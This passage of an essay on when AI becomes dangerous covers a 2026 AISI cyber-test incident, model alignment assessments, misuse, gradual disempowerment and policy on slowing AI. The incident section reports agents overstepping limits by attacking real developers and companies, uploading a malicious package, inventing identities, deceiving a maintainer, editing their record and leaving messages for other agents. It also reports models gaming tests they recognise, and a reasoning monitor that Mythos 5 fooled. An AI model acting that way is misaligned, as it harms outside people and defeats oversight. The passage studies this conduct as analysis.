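The second column shows that training mostly made the model more responsive to the grader. A developer who looked only at the third column, where the rate of broken promises fell from 24 to 9 per cent, would think it had made the model more honest. This is a small, measured example of the mistake people make in Bostrom's scenario, where behaviour improves for a reason that will not last.

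This is still far from a treacherous turn. OpenAI did not release these versions, the strength of the trend varied by task, and a model can pursue a high score without seeking power. Højmark and colleagues were more concerned about what such a model does when there is no grader or the grader is easy to fool. They also found that some models recognised the ordinary version of the test and chose the answer they expected the testers to like.

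### The incident of July 2026

The best-documented case of serious wrongdoing by a model outside a laboratory exercise began as a routine test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines the most advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff asked AI agents to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network, and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in nine of its 43, or about one in five. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the Mythos 5 figure.

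In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source program. It researched the program's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left.

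Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that the deception emerged as a by-product of trying to finish a difficult task. In Samuel's terms, it was a subsidiary intention, but no programmer had specified a rule for it.

The timing is close to what Wiener feared. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July and went unnoticed for up to three days. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and staff shut down every run within about an hour.

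AISI had made the behaviour easier by leaving the internet connected and switching off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to see what the models could do at full strength. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that there was no permitted solution. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

#### Whether the model knew

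Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated "personas". If it really believed this, it made a factual mistake that better information should have corrected. Otherwise, the incident was a failure of alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits people have set.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the worst run inside a simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers edited the summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Once it included about four, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that the attack would hurt someone real and was out of bounds. Even with all 16, it continued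 the attack in every run they observed. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 runs out of 25.

The researchers called this a form of motivated reasoning. For example, Mythos 5 found instructions for an AI coding assistant in the program's files and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly bad arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They guess that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they had no access to its details.

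Järviniemi and colleagues gave Mythos 5 the correct information, and it could repeat it when asked, but its behaviour barely changed until they made the instruction extremely blunt. This casts some doubt on the idea that people can correct a weak machine.

#### How far the damage spread

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built and Anthropic ran. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and they did. In one incident Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library most programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to get into a security company's database. In another incident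 Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

These failures affected people who had nothing to do with the tests, so they were not local. But they were small, and several details support the fourth assumption. In the AISI incident a human maintainer refused the malicious code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from other kinds of tests, and found nothing else as serious as the four incidents. In those four it found no sign that a model had any goal beyond the exercise or had tried to escape oversight. An AI that breaks into a database to win a game it was assigned is reckless, but it is not trying to take over. The filters on Anthropic's public models would also have blocked the three incidents it examined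 most closely.

However, one type of monitor would have missed the PyPI attack. It uses an AI to read a model's reasoning afterwards, and that AI also accepted Mythos 5's insistence that everything was simulated.

It also matters why the harm stayed small. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 simulated scenarios similar to the original exercise and recorded models' stated reasons for not going through with an attack. Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to get an email account or pass the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. If that is typical, people were safe from it largely because it was not capable enough. We would expect this under the fourth assumption, but this kind of safety ends as models improve, and it could end well before any model is superhuman, since opening an email account doesn't require superintelligence.

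### Newer models attack less and suspect more

The same scenarios gave very different results for different models.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
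| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 look far better, and they held back for better reasons. But they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 per cent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say how much of the improvement was real.

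A rough calculation helps a little. Suppose that a model never attacks when it recognises a test, and otherwise attacks at some underlying rate:

observed rate = underlying rate × share of runs in which it does not recognise the test

For Opus 5 to have the same underlying rate as Mythos 5, 60 per cent, it would have to recognise the test in about 98 per cent of runs. That seems unlikely, even if a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so there has probably been some real improvement. But if Opus 5 recognised the test in 80 per cent of runs, its underlying rate would be 5 per cent, five times the figure in the table.

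GPT-6 Astra's figure of 32 per cent could instead be too high. In 89 per cent of its runs, its output described the tool results as fabricated. Models tend to behave worse when they treat a situation as simulated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet. But a model can also treat the same situation as a test of its character, which tends to prevent bad behaviour.

The figures also depend heavily on who designed the test. In Anthropic's reconstruction of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent. In AISI's scenarios, the rate was 1 per cent or less. The newer models acted harmfully in Anthropic's reconstruction only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

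Bostrom expected the first stage to produce a smooth record of smarter and safer machines, but the actual record is messier. OpenAI's successive models went from 0 to 7 to 32 per cent, and Anthropic's got much worse before they got better. This is good news in one respect, because developers have had warnings that the researchers in Bostrom's scenario never got. But the most recent improvement is worrying because it came with a growing ability to spot tests, and a clean record stops being informative when models can do that.

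### People who misuse weaker machines

An off switch doesn't protect against someone who is deliberately using the machine to do harm, and such a person doesn't need a superhuman machine. A model with the knowledge of a good virologist can provide that knowledge to people who could never have acquired it themselves. The risk of misuse depends on how much more capable the machine is than its user, and that gap can be very wide while the machine is still inferior to the best experts.

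Gates came round to this view over about three years. In his March 2023 essay, quoted in a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, he called fears about AI "understandable and valid" but wanted to balance them against its ability to improve people's lives. His January 2026 annual letter, reproduced by Pringle (2026) in *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full*, is more specific. He wrote that the two big challenges of the next decade are the use of AI by "bad actors" and disruption to the job market. He recalled his 2015 talk warning that the world was not ready for a pandemic, and said an even greater risk now was that a group outside any government would use open-source AI to design a biological weapon.

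In his 2015 forecast, job losses were the only serious harm in the first stage. He now placed the possibility of a man-made plague in the same decade. He expected the effect on jobs to grow over the next five years, beginning with software. Warehouse work and telephone support would follow once the machines were more capable. His two challenges did not include machines escaping human control, although he wrote that there is no upper limit on how intelligent AI will get. So by January he had given up the idea that the stage of useful work would be safe, some months before he stopped treating loss of control as a distant worry.

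AI companies also act as if misuse were a present danger. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only by invitation, through a defensive cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The general public got Fable 5, a sibling model with built-in safety filters. Mythos 5 could not reliably get itself an email account, yet Anthropic gave up a lot of revenue by restricting access to it.

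Invitation-only access and filters work only while the developer controls the model. Gates was right to specify open-source tools, because anyone who has downloaded a model's parameters can run it without filters, and nobody can withdraw it. The danger from misuse therefore depends on the abilities of the best freely available model as well as the best model overall.

A biological attack carried out with a machine's help would be caused by people and would not put machines in charge of anything, so such misuse does not change the danger date, D. But a government that timed its precautions to D could be unprepared for an attack that killed a very large number of people.

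### Whether the working stage is itself the danger

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and his colleagues, goes further and argues that people could lose control because machines do useful work, without any attack or treacherous turn. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can supply all of this more cheaply, these institutions can carry on without people.

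Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises how this would happen. In the economy, machines would replace human labour and then human decisions. In culture, material made by AI would crowd out what people make, and might exploit their weaknesses. In politics, an efficient bureaucracy run by AI would need democratic participation less and less. Each step might look sensible to whoever took it, but the process would eventually become effectively irreversible. In a related scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, moderate harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses.

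On this view, the staged prediction places the danger too late. People would begin to lose control around the work date, W, and would lose more with every job that machines took over. They would therefore be losing the power to act on their preparations during the same decades that Gates hoped to use for preparing. This loss of control would require machines that were better than human experts in many connected fields, but no single machine would have to be superintelligent or have hostile goals.

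Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks such scenarios leave out how people would respond. Every feedback loop in them makes matters worse, but he thinks people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, in part over AI. The workers now at risk are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than the Luddites were. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths because their laws and institutions differ so much, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

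Jedlička has a good case against the idea that society would drift passively into irrelevance. It is less clear that resistance would succeed, and he concedes that the effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Instead of passive drift, he expects serious conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people whom it has pushed aside. The expectation of very powerful AI might be enough to set it off. He calls such a break a "social singularity", and it could come before any machine was superhuman.

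The two sides also differ over how well people could resist, which depends on how much of the work they still do. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If people do 90 per cent of the work, a general strike stops nearly everything, but if they do 10 per cent and the machines can manage without them, employers lose only about a tenth of their output. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and his colleagues expect security forces equipped with AI to hold off a revolution, the other traditional means of resistance. Past protests succeeded when workers were still needed, so they are a better guide to the years before W than to the years after it.

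Machines still do only a small share of the work, and workers have kept most of their bargaining power. Gradual disempowerment is therefore still mostly a forecast, and there is much less direct evidence for it than for reckless agents. But if Kulveit and his colleagues are right, waiting for clear evidence would be a mistake, because by the time it appeared, people would already have lost much of their influence.

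## What the prediction implied about when to act

Kulveit and his colleagues warn against waiting for clear evidence of danger, but people who expected machines to be useful and harmless for a long time have often recommended waiting. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", gave his reasons for waiting in 1972.

### McCarthy's letter to Michie

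That spring Michie was organising a conference on the social effects of machine intelligence. McCarthy wrote to him on 21 April with eleven numbered points he planned to make there. He thought people could probably write programs more intelligent than themselves in every way, but would first need some fundamental discoveries, which might take five years or five hundred.

He was relaxed about the first stage. He thought systems based on what researchers already knew would raise productivity much as other inventions had, and would change society less than home computer terminals would. He expected the second stage to move quickly, because a machine as intelligent as a person would become far more intelligent when run on the next generation of computer.

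McCarthy described two ways of building such a machine. He preferred the first, in which people would work out what intelligence is and then program it. In the second, a system would improve itself in ways nobody understood, and he thought this could be dangerous. If a machine were programmed to make its designer press a reward button, controlling the designer might be easier than pleasing him. In 1972 such systems were too primitive to do harm.

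He concluded that policy on human-level machines could wait. By the time people understood AI well enough to build such machines, they would know much more about the consequences of each policy, and they could also ask the machine.

The first of these reasons holds only if people build AI in the way McCarthy preferred, and they did not. Developers learned to train modern models before they understood them, and they still cannot fully explain what the training produces. Asking the machine for advice is also risky if it might be trying to get hold of the reward button. In experiments on OpenAI's o3, training made the model respond more to whatever its grader rewarded, which is a mild version of the case that worried McCarthy.

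McCarthy's argument required that understanding come before the machines did. It did not require a gap of decades, which he could hardly have promised with a range of five to five hundred years.

### The meeting at the Villa Serbelloni

The conference took place from 11 to 15 June 1972 on Lake Como in Italy, with funding from the Rockefeller Foundation. Powell (2023) reconstructed it from archives in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*. Ten men took part, including Michie, McCarthy, Cordell Green of Stanford, and researchers from Xerox, IBM and Mitsubishi Electric. The only one from outside the field was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland with a personal interest in the subject. William Olson, who ran the villa, thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

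Green wrote up the risks they discussed:

- people losing freedom as machines take over decisions
- people losing control of systems too complex to understand
- automatic networks that run cities without regard for human values
- help for "political megalomaniacs"
- democratic governments using machines to watch, persuade and coerce their citizens
- cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence

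It is a good list, and most of it does not require a machine as intelligent as a person. The group discussed some countermeasures, such as state monitoring of who had access to large databases, and research on programs that could make sense of other programs. But in the conclusion they all signed, they recommended no action. They acknowledged "increasingly important social consequences" from computing and automation, and added that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

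Rosamund Powell, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, calls the claim that 1972 was "too early" disingenuous and thinks it partly reflected threats to funding. The mathematician James Lighthill, who was reviewing British AI research for the government, recommended moving money from robots to practical applications and was especially critical of Michie's work. His report came out in 1973, but Michie knew what to expect from it when he settled the agenda. In April 1971 Michie had planned a meeting entirely about threats, with "social responsibility" in its title. The title later changed to "social implications", and Green's report gave about as much space to benefits as to risks.

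This explanation fits Michie better than McCarthy, who worked in California and gave his reasons in a private letter seven weeks before the meeting. Powell herself attributes McCarthy's position mainly to his confidence in AI, which he expected to give people better policy advice than they could get in 1972. The evidence about Michie is mostly timing, and his later conduct complicates it. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study of social implications, and tried to hold another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976. Balfour told him the rest of the group seemed to have little enthusiasm. Michie wanted to continue more than the others did, even though his funding was most at risk, and they may have failed to act simply because they weren't interested.

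### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave what became the best-known argument for waiting. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars, according to Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*. People might have to deal with a crowded Mars in hundreds of years, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now", as he put it in the longer passage reproduced in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*. ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI.)

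*The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that Ng repeated the Mars line at a San Francisco conference in March 2016 and predicted in the same talk that robots would take people's jobs. He expected job losses first and dangerous machines much later, if at all.

The joke depends on a long gap as well as a distant start. Suppose that a thousand people settle on Mars and that their numbers grow by 2 per cent a year. To reach a billion, the population has to grow a millionfold, which takes:

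ln(1,000,000) ÷ ln(1.02) ≈ 698 years

The settlers would have nearly seven centuries to notice the problem, and they could see it in every census. People would have no such opportunity with a technology that goes from useful to dangerous in a few years, even if the useful stage is a long way off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later compared the situation instead to planning to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people will breathe there.

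### The White House in 2016

The National Science and Technology Council also favoured concentrating on nearer problems. In October 2016 it published a report with a covering letter calling human-level general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. The Council concluded that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the right policies for the near and medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said governments should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused and fund some research on longer-term capabilities, which would also be the best preparation for anything worse.

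This is a better argument than distance alone. If the same policy is best in both cases, nobody has to settle which case is true, and the conclusion holds even if danger is close. But the argument fails if there is a worthwhile policy that makes sense only if the fears are justified. Bill Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, offered one within weeks in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016). He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and methods of every advanced AI system. He also wanted governments to look for powerful systems as they look for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which few people would think worth the trouble for software that only labels photographs.

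The committee's covering letter was dated 12 October. That day, according to MIT News, *Wired* published an interview in which President Barack Obama discussed AI with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab. In the passage MIRI reproduces, Obama thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would indicate general intelligence was approaching. He expected that if it took three decades, or five, his generation's children or grandchildren would "see it coming and figure it out".

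Obama was predicting that there would be warning and that there would be enough time after it to figure out what to do. He was partly right about the warning, since anyone who followed AI after 2016 could watch the models improve. Whether there is enough time depends on how long the remaining work takes.

### A rule for when to start

Let L be the number of years people need to work out how to keep very capable machines under control and to put the safeguards in place. If they start at W, when machines visibly do much of the work, they finish in the year W + L. The danger arrives in the year W + G. Waiting until W is therefore safe only if:

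G ≥ L

The table applies this to Gates's gap, taken as 30 years, and to the 18 months that the AI Futures Project used for the time from automated programming to AI better than top experts. The 18-month interval does not start at W, so it is only an example of a short gap.

| Time needed for safety work (L) | Start at W, with G = 30 years | Start at W, with G = 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 29 years to spare | 6 months to spare |
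| 2 years | 28 years to spare | 6 months late |
| 10 years | 20 years to spare | 8.5 years late |
| 40 years | 10 years late | 38.5 years late |

If machines become dangerous 30 years after they start doing useful work, work on the problem can wait until they are useful, unless the problem is extremely hard. If the gap is 18 months, waiting works only if the problem is quite easy. If machines become dangerous before they do useful work, waiting until they are useful is too late, however long the problem takes to solve.

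Nobody knows L. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's view that slowing AI enough to gain "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks "many years" of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. Amodei and Lifland were both estimating the extra time needed as of 2026, after more than a decade of research on the problem, so L would be longer if measured from the beginning.

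Uncertainty about G does not justify the advice to wait. Someone who waited for the start of Davidson's interval would be too late in half of his runs if L were three years, and in nine out of ten if L were 12.5 years. Someone who waited until machines were visibly doing the work would probably start even later.

### Whether anyone would sound an alarm

The rule assumes that people start work on the day W arrives. In practice they have to notice, and then agree that it is time. If that takes R years, the condition becomes:

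G ≥ R + L

Yudkowsky argued in October 2017 that R might have no end. His essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Among students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. People in a group look to each other to judge whether something is wrong, and each person sees the others looking calm.

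A fire alarm lets people leave a building without worrying about looking foolish, even though most alarms are false. Yudkowsky thought that nothing would do the same for AI. He expected that respectable people would still be able to call general AI decades away, however impressive a new system was, and that anyone who disagreed in public would risk embarrassment.

Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would know when a breakthrough was near. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, one suggested getting a robot to empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, which is still difficult. Another suggested scoring 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd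 schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, on which the best programs then scored 50 or 60. Programs reached about 90 per cent in 2019, around the time the two years ran out or soon after.

The years since 2017 support him in part. Patel and Erdil both watched AI prove famous theorems in 2026, and they still disagree by about a decade on when machines will match people at everything. But ChatGPT had some of the effect of an alarm. Within six months of its release, hundreds of researchers and executives had publicly compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and within a year the British government had held an international summit on AI safety. Worrying became respectable, but people still didn't agree on what to do or how soon.

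If the treacherous turn is possible, the last stage might come without warning. Someone who waited for a serious betrayal by a machine before acting would then be too late to prevent it.

### Starting early, and what it might waste

In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Arizona State University, complained that critics of Bostrom kept pointing out how limited current AI was, as if that settled the matter. He replied that safety research could still be worthwhile today even if highly intelligent machines were decades away, because keeping them safe is such a large problem. In terms of the rule, the critics were estimating D and leaving out L.

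Some of the people who wrote to the White House in 2016 agreed, in excerpts collected by MIRI. Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, wanted public money to help researchers tackle the problem early rather than react to serious failures afterwards. Machine learning had advanced because researchers built things to see what happened, and Andrew Critch of MIRI worried that this was a poor way to approach the first superintelligent machine. He wanted a theory that people could use to predict how such a machine would behave before they switched it on, even for testing.

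The most serious objection to this is Ng's claim that such work was not productive. Researchers who do not know what a system will look like can easily solve the wrong problem. Anyone designing detailed safeguards at the Villa Serbelloni in 1972 would have designed them for programs made of hand-written rules. Powell points out that the harms on the group's list eventually came from neural networks, a method the group had not considered. Early warnings can also damage credibility. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, told the White House that officials should not speak in alarming terms about a risk nobody could quantify.

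But the list was still useful fifty years later, even though the technology had changed completely. Early work on what could go wrong, and on who should be responsible, seems to last better than early work on technical details, though some technical work has lasted too. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short clips looked better. For safety reasons, they wanted a way to give machines goals that are hard to write down. Five years later the same method turned language models into usable assistants. That made the models much easier to sell, which probably brought dangerous systems closer.

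Even if early work is mostly wasted, waiting does not follow. Suppose that safety takes ten years of work by people who know what the systems look like, that G is 18 months, and that a year of work before W is worth only a fifth as much as a year after it. Researchers can do 1.5 years of the work after W. The other 8.5 have to come from before it, and take:

8.5 × 5 = 42.5 years

People could start 8.5 years before W if early work were fully effective, but it is so inefficient that they have to start 42.5 years before. There is no reason to start early only if early work has no effect, and in that case the only option when the gap is short is to lengthen it. Employing more people might help, though ten times as many researchers rarely finish in a tenth of the time.

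### Gradual release

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman argued that the company should release a series of steadily more capable systems, so that society could learn from each one, instead of building a very powerful system in private before releasing it. He said this would let people and governments see for themselves what AI was good and bad at, and give the economy time to adjust and legislators time to write rules. OpenAI would also find out how its systems failed while the failures were still small.

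Altman also thought that starting sooner might make the later stages slower. If developers reach general AI while chips are scarce, they can't immediately run it on an enormous scale. If they wait until the world has far more chips, a new discovery could take effect all at once.

If this works, it shortens both R and L, because the public notices earlier and researchers have something real to study. Researchers have learned a lot from released models that they could not have learned from theory. But a successful product also shortens G. ChatGPT attracted competitors and heavy investment, and both made the next systems arrive sooner.

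The policy also prepares people only for the systems companies release. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to invited users, and an internal research version of Claude proved VP ≠ VNP. The public is adapting to systems weaker than the best ones, while AI companies are using their own models to speed up research.

### Slowing down in 2026

By the summer of 2026, many people at AI companies wanted to lengthen the gap. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They thought that AI research might soon be automated, that society might need more time, and that nobody yet had the technical or political tools to slow every developer at once. They asked the American government to support an international effort to create those tools. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, added that people should build them "before we need them", which is nearly the opposite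 of Obama's advice.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) came out in favour of slowing down in September. He had become convinced that investing in safety was not enough and that capabilities had to improve more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest part of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its parameters from theft. According to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, no incident had prompted the delay.

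Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so they should have better methods by the time the training run starts.

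The forecasters were more impressed by another of Amodei's ideas, a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model to develop further ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Median delay estimated by the AI Futures Project |
|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones one training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
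| A 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months for AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |

Gould and Bostock used the same project's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is modest because research carries on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. At a little over two days gained for each day of waiting, gaining a full year would take a wait of about six months:

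365 ÷ (126 ÷ 60) ≈ 174 days

The longer wait also gained fewer days for each day of waiting than the shorter one did, so the true figure is probably higher.

The six-week delay does almost nothing to lengthen G, but it could have other benefits. Better security could stop someone from stealing the model, and better alignment could make the model safer, even if the delay does not postpone the arrival of anything dangerous. A company that voluntarily gives up six weeks also makes it harder for other companies to claim that slowing down is impossible.

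How much further one country can go depends on its lead. Amodei put the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If American companies used all of a 12-month lead, an 18-month gap would become:

18 + 12 = 30 months

This would be enough if L were two years, but far too little if it were ten. The length of L is the main reason Lifland and Amodei disagree about what to do next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he does not think companies are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence.

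### Laws already passed

California passed the first US law on the safety of the most advanced AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

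New York and Illinois have followed. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) put the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue.

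Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July (WGLT, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It also starts in 2027, and goes further than the others by requiring a yearly independent audit of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*).

These laws contradict the White House's reasoning of 2016, because legislators wrote them for catastrophic risks that ordinary privacy and safety rules do not cover. They are still fairly mild. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compared all three and found that they centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model's release or training.

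California's law gives a rough idea of how long a government takes to respond. It came into force 37 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which is about twice as long as an 18-month gap, and it only requires companies to disclose what they are doing. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, but Lifland and his colleagues expect that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably exist in 2027.
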